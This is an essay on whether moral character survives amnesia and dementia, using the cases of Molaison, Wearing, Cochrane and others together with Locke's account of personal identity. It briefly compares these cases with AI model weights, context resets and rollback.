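# Whether moral character survives memory loss: amnesia, dementia and artificial learners

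## The question, and the kinds of memory and character it concerns

Moral character is a person's lasting dispositions to judge, feel and act in matters of right and wrong. People acquire much of it through events such as a parent's reproach or a lie that hurt a friend. Brain injury and dementia can take away the memory of these events. The question is whether the character that the events helped to form is lost too. Neuropsychologists study this question in patients with memory loss, and philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over how much of a person depends on memory.

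A hypothetical woman was taught honesty as a child. In one lesson, when she was seven, her father made her return a bar of chocolate to a shop. When she is fifty, an illness erases her memories of all these lessons. A week later, a cashier gives her ten pounds too much in change. She may well give it back, although she can't recall any occasion on which she was taught to. This would be surprising if honesty consisted in consulting memories of one's experiences, because she has none left to consult. But the lessons may have left her with a disposition (a standing tendency to respond in a certain way, whether or not she remembers where it came from), in which case we would expect her to return the money.

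An invented case cannot show which of these two views is right. Evidence from real patients might, but their injuries are seldom as clear-cut as hers, and we need some terms to describe what each of them has lost.

### Kinds of memory and kinds of amnesia

Episodic memory is the memory of particular events one lived through, such as the rain on the morning one started a new job. *Mathematical modeling of human memory* describes its content as what happened, where and when, and adds that retrieving an episode brings an impression of reliving it. Semantic memory holds facts without the circumstances of learning them. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember when they learned it. Semantic memory also includes facts about oneself, such as a date of birth. Procedural memory holds skills, like riding a bicycle, that people learn by practice and then use without recalling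 the practice.

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory, but the distinction is less sharp than it first seemed. According to *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Tulving came to treat episodic memory as a specialised subsystem within a broader semantic framework, and more recent accounts describe interacting brain networks that may support both. The distinction is still useful here because patients can lose much of one and keep much of the other. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes people who can give their home address and the name of their school but cannot clearly picture any single moment from their past.

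Honesty has no obvious place in this scheme. The afternoon in the shop belongs to episodic memory. The woman knows that stealing is wrong much as she knows capital cities, so semantic memory could preserve that knowledge. Her reluctance to pocket the extra money is more like a skill, because repetition built it and it works without recall. But a person can use a skill for any end, and honesty is partly a matter of which ends a person cares about. So evidence that amnesic patients keep their skills does not by itself show that they keep their values.

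Amnesia comes in two forms. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting memories of events after damage begins, so a man might talk to his new neighbour for an hour and introduce himself again the next morning. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the damage. For example, a woman comes round after an accident and cannot recall her wedding two years earlier. Many patients have both. *Remote Memory in Epilepsy* describes Henry Molaison, the best-known amnesic patient, as having severe anterograde and moderate retrograde amnesia after brain surgery in 1953. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* points out that the anterograde form can also occur with little or no retrograde loss.

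Someone with purely anterograde amnesia still remembers the lessons of childhood, so steady good conduct in that person is only weak evidence that values can persist without episodic memories. The older memories may still be sustaining those values. Such a patient can show whether values stay the same or change when new experiences are not remembered. Retrograde amnesia is a closer test of whether values depend on episodic memories because it removes memories of the lessons themselves.

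### What the hippocampus and the vmPFC do

Much of the evidence comes from damage to two regions of the brain. One is the hippocampus, which lies in the medial temporal lobe on each side of the brain. People need it to form new episodic memories and to relive old ones. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, patients whose hippocampus is destroyed on both sides retain no new information and have extensive gaps in their memory of the past. They keep their language and most of their general knowledge, and they perform normally or nearly normally on many tests of implicit learning, which needs no conscious recall. McCormick and colleagues report wide acceptance that vivid recall depends on the hippocampus however old the event, but they also cite a group that disagrees.

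The hippocampus seems to support imagination as well as memory. Patients without a working hippocampus have trouble picturing their own future, or even a made-up scene, and according to one theory its basic function is to construct coherent scenes. This complicates any test of their morals, because a patient who gives an unusual answer to a moral question may have unusual values or may be unable to picture what the act would lead to.

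The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, contributes to decisions, emotion and social behaviour. Researchers often study it with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, in which some decks bring large wins but even larger losses. Healthy players learn to avoid those decks. People with vmPFC damage keep drawing from them, and are more likely than others to choose a small reward now over a larger one later. Patients with hippocampal damage also do badly at the card game, because they fail to learn which decks are good, but they show no preference for the risky ones and are generally as willing as anyone else to wait for a larger reward.

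Phineas Gage, the most famous person with prefrontal damage, survived an iron rod through the front of his head in 1848. Two weeks later he recognised his mother and uncle and remembered people who had visited him. Yet his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage had become fitful, irreverent and impatient of advice, and that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". If that account is right, a person can keep his memories and lose his restraint, so having the memories is not enough for good conduct. Only people who have lost their memories can show whether good conduct is possible without them.

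Even the first half of this is open to doubt. Much of what we know about the change comes from Harlow's 1868 report, published twenty years after the accident, and no test at the time could have detected a subtler memory problem. Later patients with vmPFC damage do have such problems. In one study they described single moments from their past as fully as healthy people did, but in another, which asked about whole events, they could recall little detail. Three large bundles of fibres also connect the two regions, so an injury to one can cut off the other. Many vmPFC injuries come from burst blood vessels that surgeons close with a metal clip, and the clip can rule out the MRI scan that would show how far the damage extends. It is therefore too simple to assign memory to one region and morals to the other.

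### Locke on how far back a person reaches

The best-known philosophical account of memory and the person is John Locke's, from the 1690s. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He argued that consciousness makes it the same, so a person reaches as far back as that consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts, and no further. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, notes that philosophers and psychologists usually take Locke's account to be about what is now called episodic memory, so that being the person who did something means being able to remember doing it.

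Locke was concerned with accountability. He called "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions and their merit to someone. He argued that punishing Socrates awake for what Socrates asleep thought, when the waking Socrates was never conscious of it, would be as wrong as punishing a man for what his twin did.

Two eighteenth-century objections to Locke's memory account of personal identity are still discussed. Joseph Butler said the account was circular. Someone can remember an act as his own only if he is already the person who did it, so the memory cannot be what makes him that person. Thomas Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy standard, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging when he captures the standard. The general remembers capturing the standard but has entirely forgotten the flogging.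 By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the same test also implies that he is not, because he does not remember being flogged.

Locke's defenders often reply that he did not mean memory by "consciousness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes several such readings. Margaret Atherton, for example, takes him to mean that consciousness is to a person roughly what life is to an animal, a single continuing centre that forgetting need not interrupt.

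Perhaps the flogging cured the general of stealing and he has been honest ever since without knowing why, or perhaps it had no effect. This makes no difference to who he is under Locke's test, which concerns which past deeds belong to a person, not what that person is now inclined to do. Locke's twins could be equally honest and would still be two people. A reformed thief who remembers every theft is, by the test, the same person as the thief, but with a different character. So someone could accept Locke's view and still think that character outlives memory, or reject it and think that character fades as memory does.

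Some later philosophers bring the two closer together. Marya Schechtman, whose proposal Klein discusses, wants the test of whether someone is the same person to include their desires, goals, values and beliefs as well as their memories. The survival of values would then be part of what it means for a person to survive. Researchers would still need to study patients to find out whether values persist when memories are gone.

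### Judgment, feeling and conduct, and what to keep apart from them

*Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter on the psychology of character, describes it as dispositions to think, feel and act morally. In the case of the woman and the cashier, these dispositions affect whether she thinks it wrong to keep the money, whether keeping it would trouble her, and whether she hands it back.

Some researchers have long doubted whether people have such dispositions at all. In 1928 Hartshorne and May reported that children's honesty in one situation correlated with their honesty in another at only about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Newer studies reviewed in the chapter find much more consistency. Meindl and colleagues had college students record their own honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. Behaviour at one point in a day correlated with behaviour later that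 day at between 0.35 and 0.74, and averages for one half of the study correlated with averages for the other half at between 0.66 and 0.97. Self-reports could partly reflect a settled opinion of oneself. Bollich and colleagues avoided this problem by having coders classify snippets of participants' speech, and still found correlations above 0.47. The gain from averaging matters for patients because the record is sometimes an anecdote, and one kind act or lapse is weak evidence of anyone's character.

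A person can also lose some parts of character while keeping others. McCormick and colleagues describe vmPFC patients who told strangers inappropriately personal things without the usual embarrassment. When the same patients watched themselves on videotape, they were as embarrassed as anyone would be. They knew the rule and could feel embarrassed afterwards about breaking it, but neither the knowledge nor the feeling guided their behaviour at the time. A questionnaire about right and wrong could miss this problem entirely.

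Trait self-knowledge is knowing what one is like, such as kind, stubborn or shy. It is easy to mistake for character, because character is usually measured by asking people to describe themselves. Klein and his colleagues tested D.B., a man of 79 who could not recollect anything he had ever done after a cardiac arrest. They asked him twice which personality traits described him. His answers were consistent and matched how other people saw him. He could not do the same for his daughter, with whom he lived. So knowledge of one's own traits can survive the loss of every memory of the episodes it might have been based on. But the test did not observe whether D.B. acted kindly or honestly, and a dishonest man can consistently believe he is honest. Klein says explicitly that such patients keep a stable belief about themselves, which may differ from what others think of them.

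Perceived identity is the degree to which observers feel that someone is still the same person. Gage's friends were reporting this when they said that he was no longer Gage. Their impression may have been a good guide to a change in his conduct, but it also reflected how they judged identity. The essential moral self hypothesis holds that people treat moral traits as the most central part of who someone is. If so, observers may give moral traits special weight when they judge whether someone is still the same person.

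Each case in the following sections covers only some of these things. Written dilemmas record judgment, and sometimes feeling, if the researchers also measure sweating. Decades of notes by a patient's carers and doctors record conduct, though seldom systematically. A survey of relatives records perceived identity. A good result on one does not by itself establish a good result on another.

### Weights, context, memory store and checkpoints

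A version of the same question arises for AI models. Training a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights determine how the model tends to respond, and they do not change in ordinary use. The context is the text the model is working from, such as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Clearing the context is called a context reset. Some systems also keep notes or records outside the weights, in a memory store, and the software gives them to the model in later sessions. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, which is called rollback, but the model then loses all later training.

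Suppose training has given a model a tendency to tell users the truth. The model will not normally have anything like a dated recollection of the examples responsible, so from the start it is in roughly the position of the woman with the extra ten pounds. A context reset leaves the weights unchanged, so the tendency remains. But if the model was truthful only because of an instruction in its context or a note in its memory store, deleting that text may end the truthfulness too. Rolling back to earlier weights removes whatever tendencies the later training produced, along with anything else the model learned in that period. No form of human amnesia is known to do that so completely.

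## Henry Molaison and Clive Wearing: conduct observed through decades of amnesia

Few people with amnesia have been observed as patiently as Henry Molaison and Clive Wearing. Molaison, an American, lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, and researchers followed him until his death in 2008. Wearing, an English musician, lost that ability to an infection in 1985. His wife, his doctors and several film crews have described his conduct and feelings in daily life.

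### Molaison's operation

Molaison had minor seizures from the age of ten and major ones from fifteen, and drugs did not control them. His family doctor sent his parents to William Beecher Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Hartford, Connecticut. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, Scoville was then operating on the temporal lobes of patients with psychosis, and had noticed that two who also had epilepsy had fewer seizures afterwards. Recordings from Molaison's brain showed no single place where his seizures began, so Scoville decided to operate on both sides of the brain. Molaison was 27 at the time, according to Popular Science's *Who Was H.M.?*

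Scoville removed much of each hippocampus, some of the cortex around it and most of the amygdala, a neighbouring structure that contributes to fear and other emotions. Corkin, Amaral and colleagues (1997), in *H. M.'s Medial Temporal Lobe Lesion*, later mapped the damage with MRI and found it was smaller than Scoville had estimated. Augustinack, van der Kouwe and colleagues (2014), in *H.M.'s Contributions to Neuroscience*, list about two centimetres of the tail of the hippocampus among the tissue Molaison kept. Nobody established whether that remnant worked.

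The seizures became much rarer, but Molaison could now hold on to new information for only about thirty seconds, or longer if he kept repeating it. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he did not recognise the hospital staff, could not find the bathroom and did not remember that a favourite uncle had died three years earlier. His intelligence was unaffected. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at 44 and 112 in his early seventies. He could also learn some things by slow repetition. Five years after the operation he moved to a new house, and after years of walking through its rooms he could draw an accurate floor plan.

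Molaison is famous for anterograde amnesia, but his memory of life before the operation was damaged too. Suzanne Corkin, the neuroscientist who studied him for most of his life, once asked him for his favourite memory of his mother. He answered that she was just his mother. When Corkin suggested a holiday or a birthday, he said that his father came from the South, where people did not celebrate Christmas as they did in the North. He could not describe any event with either parent that happened at a particular time and place. He still knew facts about his childhood, so he may have known that his parents disapproved of lying, but he apparently could not recall any occasion when they told him so.

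### What Corkin reported

Corkin met Molaison nine years after the operation and worked with him for 46 years, according to *Permanent Present Tense*, The Week's notice of her book about him. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, she described him as quiet, polite and congenial, and said he greeted all strangers as friends. When they walked between MIT buildings, he would cup her elbow to guide her along the pavement. Brenda Milner, who had studied him before Corkin, noted with her colleagues in 1968 that he apologised for forgetting the names of people he had just met.

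Corkin also wrote that Molaison had a conscience and held himself to high standards of right and wrong. As an example, she reported that he had dreamed of being a neurosurgeon but said his glasses ruled it out, because blood might spurt onto them and he might then miss his target and hurt the patient. He evidently thought the risk of harming someone was a good reason to give up something he wanted. But he was judging an imaginary operation, and the judgment required no sacrifice from him.

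Her evidence of his altruism is mostly what he said about the research. When she asked him about Scoville, he said that the surgeon had done research on all kinds of people, and then, "What he learned about me helped others too, and I'm glad about that." He gave a similar answer in the MIT interview she reported, when asked how he felt about being tested: "What they find out about me helps them to help other people." He and his legal conservator signed a form donating his brain to science.

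His gladness is striking because he could hardly have been remembering earlier tests, or anyone who had thanked him for them. But the remark could have become a stock phrase, like "I'm having an argument with myself", which he sometimes used when he did not know an answer. He had learned his new address by repetition, and the researchers had decades in which to tell him that he was helping people. A phrase learned this way may still express something the speaker cares about, but if Molaison learned it in the laboratory, it is poor evidence that a value he held before 1953 had lasted.

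Other reports describe Molaison as less calm. The journalist Luke Dittrich, Scoville's grandson, published a book about the case, *Patient H.M.*, in 2016. According to Discover's review of it, Molaison was usually passive but sometimes threatened suicide after his surgery, and on rare occasions he was physically aggressive. Late in life he had tinnitus so bad that he once asked for a gun to kill himself. Despair is not a moral failing, and a decent man can lash out a few times in fifty-five years. To judge the aggression, we would need to know what set it off and whom he hurt, if anyone.

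### Clive Wearing

Wearing was a conductor, keyboard player and authority on Renaissance music who worked for BBC Radio 3. In March 1985, when he was 46, he contracted herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. Since then he has remembered events for between seven and thirty seconds. He constantly believes he has just woken from a coma, and he asks why no doctor has come to see him. His carers gave him a diary, and at 8:31 one morning he wrote that he was now really awake for the first time. He wrote much the same at 9:06 and 9:34. He usually crossed out earlier entries, because he recognised the handwriting as his own but did not believe he had written them.

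The neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson, with Alan Baddeley and Narinder Kapur, published a clinical description of Wearing in 1995. They found his amnesia unusually severe and reported that he had lost general knowledge as well as memories of events. His conviction that he had only just woken had lasted more than nine years, and they thought it was probably a delusion rather than a consequence of the amnesia. This matters when judging his character from his behaviour, because much of what upsets him seems to follow from that conviction.

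Deborah Wearing, who married Clive the year before his infection, gives the family's account in her memoir, *Forever Today*. He knows that he has children from an earlier marriage but cannot remember their names. His love for Deborah has lasted. He greets her with joy whenever she enters the room, as if they had been apart for years or were meeting for the first time, even if she left only a moment ago. His joy cannot come from remembering her last visit. Still, devotion to one person is a narrow part of moral character, since a man can adore his wife and cheat everyone else.

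Wearing also kept his musical ability, and can sight-read, play difficult keyboard pieces and conduct a choir. The neurologist Oliver Sacks recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Wearing could turn to each player in an orchestra at the right moment, yet within five seconds of the end of a symphony had no memory of having finished it. Sacks now seems a less reliable witness than he once did, because his private journals show that he embellished or invented parts of an earlier book of case histories. However, Jonathan Miller also made a film about Wearing.

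Wearing's skill alone does not show that he still cared about music, but an answer he gave in a documentary broadcast in 2005 is better evidence. Asked what he missed about his old life, he replied, "The fact that I was a musician. And in love." In the same conversation, however, he said that he had never been bored or upset since his illness. In fact, he had been agitated and angry in the early years, with unstable moods and little control over his emotions, and he could still become angry when people asked about his situation. He had forgotten all of this. His answers may therefore show what he feels while he is speaking, but they are not evidence of how he has behaved.

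Many times a day, Wearing believes that he has just come round after a long illness and that no doctor has been to see him. Most people would be angry in that position, so his anger may not show that his character had changed for the worse. The infection may also have directly weakened his control over his temper. The record does not allow us to separate these explanations.

### How far the descriptions can be trusted

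Nobody measured either man's character before his brain was damaged. A MercatorNet review of Corkin's book reports that Molaison was already pleasant and passive before surgery, and *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* repeats the usual view that his personality was unimpaired. Both may be right, but a person can be polite after a brain injury and still have changed greatly. *Memory as Social Glue* describes another amnesic patient, Kent Cochrane, as very polite and friendly, though he and others recalled that he had been a thrill-seeking extrovert before his accident.

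Between 1953 and 2000, researchers repeatedly gave Molaison the same four tests of verbal knowledge and reasoning, and his scores did not change significantly. They did not track his honesty or kindness comparably. McCormick and colleagues point out that no one thoroughly examined how he made decisions involving values, and they treat Corkin's observations as anecdotes. Researchers later gave formal tests of moral judgment to other patients. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports one such study, which also used relatives' ratings of how each patient's personality had changed.

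The people who described the two men were also fond of them. Deborah Wearing was writing about her husband, and Corkin gave a eulogy for Molaison and told MIT News that he was a hero. Their affection kept both women close enough to see how the men behaved when no one was testing them, but it may also have influenced which stories they chose to tell. Corkin also had a professional reason to find it reassuring that Molaison was glad to help. According to Discover, he had no conservator for many years and was the only person consenting to the tests, and Dittrich doubts that his consent meant much.

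Discover reports that Corkin also strictly controlled access to him and banned video and audio recordings. Dittrich accused her of shredding her files, based on what she told him in a recorded interview. Undark (2016) notes that she was his only source for this, and that she sounds frustrated and annoyed on the tape. Her former department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, replied that no records had been destroyed and that it still held them. The department was defending a colleague, but its claim is specific and others could check it. If the files survive, they may record bad days that were never published, and a selection of good stories, even from a long period, doesn't show how he behaved on average.

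Both men also had few chances to profit from a lie, because other people managed their affairs. Molaison lived with his parents, then from 1974 with a woman whose first husband had been related to his mother, and from 1980 in a nursing home. Wearing has depended on carers. Amnesia also removes some temptations, since a man who forgets a quarrel within a minute cannot hold a grudge about it. But it makes some virtues harder to practise. Molaison might have cared a great deal about keeping promises and still have broken every one he had to remember for longer than a minute. His conduct could therefore make his character look better than it was in some respects and worse in others.

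Both men had lost more than their memory. Molaison's operation destroyed nearly all of the amygdala. He had trouble recognising pain, and he rated his hunger the same before and after a meal. Corkin suggested that the loss of the amygdala might also explain why the sight of his aged face in a mirror did not upset him. It could also have made him placid, which would have made it easier for him to be courteous. Wearing's infection damaged more than the hippocampus. His loss of general knowledge is consistent with this, because Corkin observed that amnesic patients who lose general knowledge also have damage to the outer part of the temporal lobe.

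Corkin wrote in 2002 that Molaison's high moral standards were consistent with his intact orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, which overlaps with the vmPFC. After his death, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014), in *Postmortem Examination of Patient H.M.'s Brain Based on Histological Sectioning*, found a small lesion there on the left side, along with widespread damage to the deep white matter. Jacopo Annese thinks that Scoville very probably caused the lesion during the operation, according to UC San Diego. Corkin said that its cause was unknown and its effect on his behaviour, if any, unclear. Molaison's frontal lobes were therefore damaged, but the lesion was small and confined to one side, so it does little to undermine the idea that they supported his good conduct.

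Because of this additional damage, we cannot blame Wearing's anger on memory loss, since something else in his brain may be responsible. The damage is less of a problem when a trait survives. If Molaison remained considerate after losing both his memory and much of his amygdala, then losing his memory did not make him inconsiderate. However, the extra damage could itself have produced some traits, and his calm may well be one of them. His worry about injuring a patient is harder to explain that way.

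### What decades of observation can establish

Molaison was polite to strangers although he could recall almost nothing about how others had treated him or what had happened when he behaved badly. His case is enough to refute the claim that people behave decently only because they can recall their own past. Nobody measured him before 1953, so he may have been more or less polite as a young man, but the claim is false either way. He could not have been returning favours he consciously remembered, since he forgot most of the people who did them. Habit probably helped him, as it helps everyone, but a habit of consideration that works without recall is one form a moral disposition can take.

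Values might outlast the memories behind them for a while and then fade because no remembered experience renews them. Only long observation could detect this. If it happened, Molaison's courtesy should have faded over the 46 years Corkin knew him, but she described no such change. Her affection for him might have hidden a slight decline from her, but it is much less likely to have hidden a collapse, especially as nearly a hundred investigators worked with him over the years. Wearing's attachment to his wife also lasted for decades, through thousands of meetings he could not remember.

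## People who lost years of their past: whether character goes back with the memories

A man of fifty who loses every memory of the past twenty years should behave as he did at thirty, with the temper and loyalties he had then, if his character depends on those memories. If the lost years left dispositions that work without recall, he should behave much as he did the week before the loss. He may do neither, because whatever destroyed his memories may also have changed him directly. The cases of Molaison and Wearing can't show which to expect, since nobody recorded what either man was like at different ages. For some other patients, a parent, partner or child could compare the patient now with how he or she was at earlier ages.

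### Kent Cochrane before and after his accident

Kent Cochrane, whom most papers call K.C., was a Canadian born in 1951. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) describes him as a boisterous boy who grew into a carefree young man. He spent late nights in bars, travelled to Mardi Gras with his fraternity brothers and took risks that often ended in injury. He worked at an engineering plant, where he drove a truck and checked machine parts. In October 1981, at thirty, he rode his motorcycle off the road on the way home from work and was unconscious for about three days.

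He never recovered a single episodic memory. *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge* (Tulving, Schacter and colleagues, 1988) reports that when he was questioned five years after the accident, he remembered none of the events that most people would remember for life. These included his brother's drowning and a fight in a bar two hours from Toronto that broke his shoulder, after which he rode home on his motorcycle. But he still had ordinary general knowledge and could explain how to change a tyre, though he did not remember ever changing one.

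The man they met was quiet, polite and cooperative. He seldom complained and said his life was good. In the neurological examination, he showed marked apathy, flattened emotion and a general indifference to his surroundings. He almost never started an activity on his own.

Cochrane's new reserve does not look like a return to an earlier self, because the record describes him as boisterous from childhood on. He had lost his memories of events from every period of his life, so the idea that character goes back with the memories does not predict which age he should have gone back to.

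One later test suggests that his new caution went beyond manners. Cards appeared on a screen one at a time, up to five, and Cochrane could stop the dealer at any point. He won if the winning card was among those showing, and the prize was larger the fewer cards were showing. In a second version, all five cards appeared at the start and the dealer removed them one by one. A risk-taker would stop with few cards in both versions, and an impulsive player would take the first option in both. Gao and colleagues report that Cochrane did neither and preferred to have at least three cards. The game did not require him to remember earlier rounds. There is no result from before 1981 to compare with this one, but it is surprising for someone with his history.

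His memory loss may have had little to do with this change. After Cochrane died in 2014, an examination of his brain found severe damage to both hippocampi, a lesion about five centimetres long in the left frontal lobe, and smaller bruises in the orbitofrontal cortex. Frontal damage can cause apathy without any memory loss. He also had few chances to be reckless, because he lived with his parents and the accident had left him with an abnormal gait and blind in part of his visual field.

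Another patient, D.A., lost much of his past without becoming withdrawn. He caught herpes encephalitis in 1993, when he was about forty, and his memory was poor for events of the previous thirty years, back to when he was about eleven. Like Cochrane, he had damage to the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex. Yet *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he kept his warm, gregarious personality and used his sense of humour to make up for his poor memory. He also seems to have still come across as an adult. However, he had not lost his past as completely as Cochrane had, and the description comes from researchers who did not know him before his illness.

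Cochrane's change from recklessness to reserve was a change in temperament, not necessarily in moral character. A reserved man may be as honest and kind as a boisterous one, and none of these reports describes how honest or kind Cochrane was before 1981. He later answered moral dilemmas by consistently putting the good of the many above the good of the few, but there are no earlier answers to compare.

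### His close relationships

About thirty years after the accident, Cochrane's mother answered a questionnaire about the people closest to him, and twenty healthy men of around his age answered it for themselves. She named five people. The healthy men averaged nearly ten, but some had only two, so five was within the normal range. Four of Cochrane's five close relationships were with his immediate family, compared with about half for the other men. He had made no new close friend since 1981, while the others had made about five each on average, though at least one had made none. The clearest difference was in social life outside the home, where he scored at the bottom of a scale that covered visits to neighbours, volunteering, and religious and social groups.

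D.A. was still outgoing, but he had made just one new close friend in the two decades after his illness. This suggests that the shortage of new friends reflects the amnesia more than either man's character, so it adds little to the evidence that the other man had become withdrawn. Someone who cannot remember meeting you will find it hard to become your friend, however warm he is. It is still possible, as another densely amnesic patient, a woman known as Angie, formed several close relationships after her injury and married again.

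People who had known Cochrane before the accident stayed close to him, although he could not recall anything they had done together. His mother rated these relationships about as close as the healthy men rated theirs, and an old friend still visited once a year. We can't tell from her answers how much Cochrane did to keep these relationships going and how much his family did for him.

### What Cochrane thought he was like

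In a study published in 1993, Endel Tulving tested whether Cochrane was aware of his own personality. He twice gave Cochrane a list of trait adjectives and asked which described him. He also asked Cochrane's mother to rate her son. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, report that Cochrane gave the same answer both times for 78 per cent of the traits, and that he and his mother agreed on 73 per cent.

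Cochrane's mother also rated him as he had been before the accident. According to Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, his description of himself matched her view of him as he was now, but not her view of him before the accident. So his picture of himself had changed since 1981. He knew, in some sense, that he was quiet, although he could not remember being quiet on any occasion since the accident.

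The comparison also addresses the worry that the man and his mother agreed only because people like to claim good traits and deny bad ones. Two people who both do this will agree quite often, even if neither has any insight. But if he had only been ticking the flattering words, his answers should also have matched her description of his earlier self, unless she thought much less of him then.

The possibility that somebody had told him is harder to rule out. Cochrane could learn facts about himself slowly through repetition. In 1986, Tulving and colleagues showed him an inspection report he had filled in at the plant. At first he did not recognise the handwriting. By the third weekly session he said that he might have written it, "Because these were the things I worked with." If a few weeks could teach him this, ten years with a family who thought of him as quiet could have taught him that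 he was quiet. His opinions of himself may therefore have come partly from his mother, who was also the check on them.

### W.J. and K.R.

W.J. had much less time to learn about herself from others. She was an eighteen-year-old American who hit her head in a fall at the start of her second term at university. Five days later, Klein and colleagues read her a list of ordinary words and, for each one, asked her to recall an event from the previous six months. She could not recall any, while three other students recalled an event for 96 per cent of the words. She still knew which classes she had taken and who her friends were.

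The researchers then gave her 80 trait adjectives and asked how well each had described her since she arrived at university. She also rated herself as she had been at school. Four weeks later, when her memories had returned, she rated her university self again.

Her two descriptions of her university self correlated at 0.74, almost the same as the 0.78 for two women who had never lost their memories. Her first description also correlated at 0.65 with her boyfriend's ratings of her, the same as for two other couples. She accepted 19 unflattering traits, such as boring and undependable, and rejected 8 attractive ones, including sociable and polite, so she was not simply flattering herself.

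While amnesic, she seems to have known something about how she had changed at university, even though she could not recall any of the events there. If she had just described the schoolgirl she still remembered and assumed she had not changed much, her account of her school self should have predicted her later, fully informed account of her university self about as well as her amnesic account did. The school account did worse, with a correlation of 0.53.

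The difference is not large, and the evidence for it is thin. It was statistically significant by the usual threshold only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Her memories also came back within a month, so the injury had blocked them, not destroyed them. Her brain kept whatever changes the six months had made to it, unlike an AI model that its developers have rolled back to an earlier version. A blocked memory might still influence how someone answers a question, even if she can't recall it.

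The study contains even less information about her conduct. Her boyfriend rated what she had been like since she arrived, and nobody recorded whether she behaved more like a schoolgirl in the weeks when she could not remember her first term.

K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, described herself in a way that did not match her conduct, which had changed since her diagnosis without her being aware of it. Juskenaite and colleagues report a 2003 study in which she rated her own traits. Her daughter and a carer at her assisted-living home both judged her ratings wrong for the woman she now was, but the ratings matched how her daughter and son-in-law remembered her from before the illness. She could also describe her daughter accurately, but not the carer, whom she had known for only two and a half years.

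K.R.'s family could see that her character had changed. From her own account alone, we might have concluded that it had survived or had returned to what it was. Any theory of how people know their own traits has to explain both how Cochrane's self-description kept up with a change in him and why hers did not.

### Stored summaries or present feelings

An obvious theory is that people work out their traits from remembered behaviour, deciding whether they are kind, for example, by recalling things they have done and seeing whether those were kind. Before they studied patients, Klein and Loftus tested this on people with normal memories. Participants judged whether a trait described them and then recalled an occasion when they had shown it. If the judgment had already called up such occasions, recall should have been quicker than after an unrelated task, but it was not. Critics replied that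 the occasions might have come to mind without affecting the timing, and Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, accept that experiments on people with intact memories cannot settle whether the theory is right. Cochrane's case comes much closer to settling it, because he had no occasions to recall.

Klein and his colleagues favour the theory that the mind gradually forms summaries of a person's behaviour, such as "I am stubborn", which survive when memories of the episodes are gone. On this view, K.R. was wrong about herself and did not know her carer because she had kept her old summaries of herself and her daughter, but her illness prevented her from revising them or forming new ones. Cochrane must then have revised his summaries after 1981, presumably by the slow kind of learning he showed with the inspection report.

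Juskenaite and colleagues propose that some patients work out their traits by imagination instead of looking them up in memory. Asked whether they are independent, these patients imagine facing a problem, notice whether they feel inclined to solve it alone, and take that inclination as a sign of how they generally behave. The authors call this introspective computation. The woman with the extra ten pounds could use it to find out that she is honest, just by imagining the cashier's mistake and noticing that she wanted to give the money back.

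This easily explains how Cochrane could describe himself. He felt quiet, so he said he was quiet, without having to learn it from anyone. It also fits D.B., who could describe his own traits but not those of the daughter he lived with, since nobody can discover another person's inclinations by introspection. Klein and his colleagues have to say instead that knowledge of one's own traits is stored separately from other general knowledge and resists brain damage unusually well. That could be true, but D.B. is the main evidence for it.

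K.R.'s case is harder to explain by introspection. If she was consulting her present inclinations, she should have described the person she had become. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that she may have sensed correctly how she would act but failed to see how others would judge it. They point out that people with frontotemporal dementia are usually unaware of dramatic changes in their personality, even though their memory is fairly good at first, while people with early Alzheimer's disease judge themselves much more accurately. They also cite a study of people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease whose self-descriptions matched neither their relatives' descriptions of them now nor those of them in the past. If these people had been relying on outdated summaries of their own character, their self-descriptions should have matched their relatives' descriptions of the past.

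Another difficulty is that Cochrane had great trouble imagining things. When he tried to think about his own future, he said that his mind was "blank", so he may not have been able to imagine how he would behave. Juskenaite and colleagues reply that this sort of introspection requires only a feeling of being drawn one way or another, not a scene with a place, a time and other people. Cochrane's other results offer some support for this, since he could sensibly weigh a small reward now against a larger one later, although he could not picture himself receiving either.

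I don't think the cases show which theory is right, and both could be partly right. A good test would be to find someone whose personality had just changed and ask him to describe himself before he had time to learn about the change. If he described the new personality, he must have used introspection. Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no study that had done this.

The disagreement affects how much these patients can tell us about character. If Cochrane and W.J. answered from their present inclinations, their answers are indirect evidence of their dispositions. W.J.'s answers would then suggest that the ways university had changed her persisted even when she could not remember being there. If they answered from stored summaries, their answers show only that they had kept some information, which could have been as out of date as K.R.'s.

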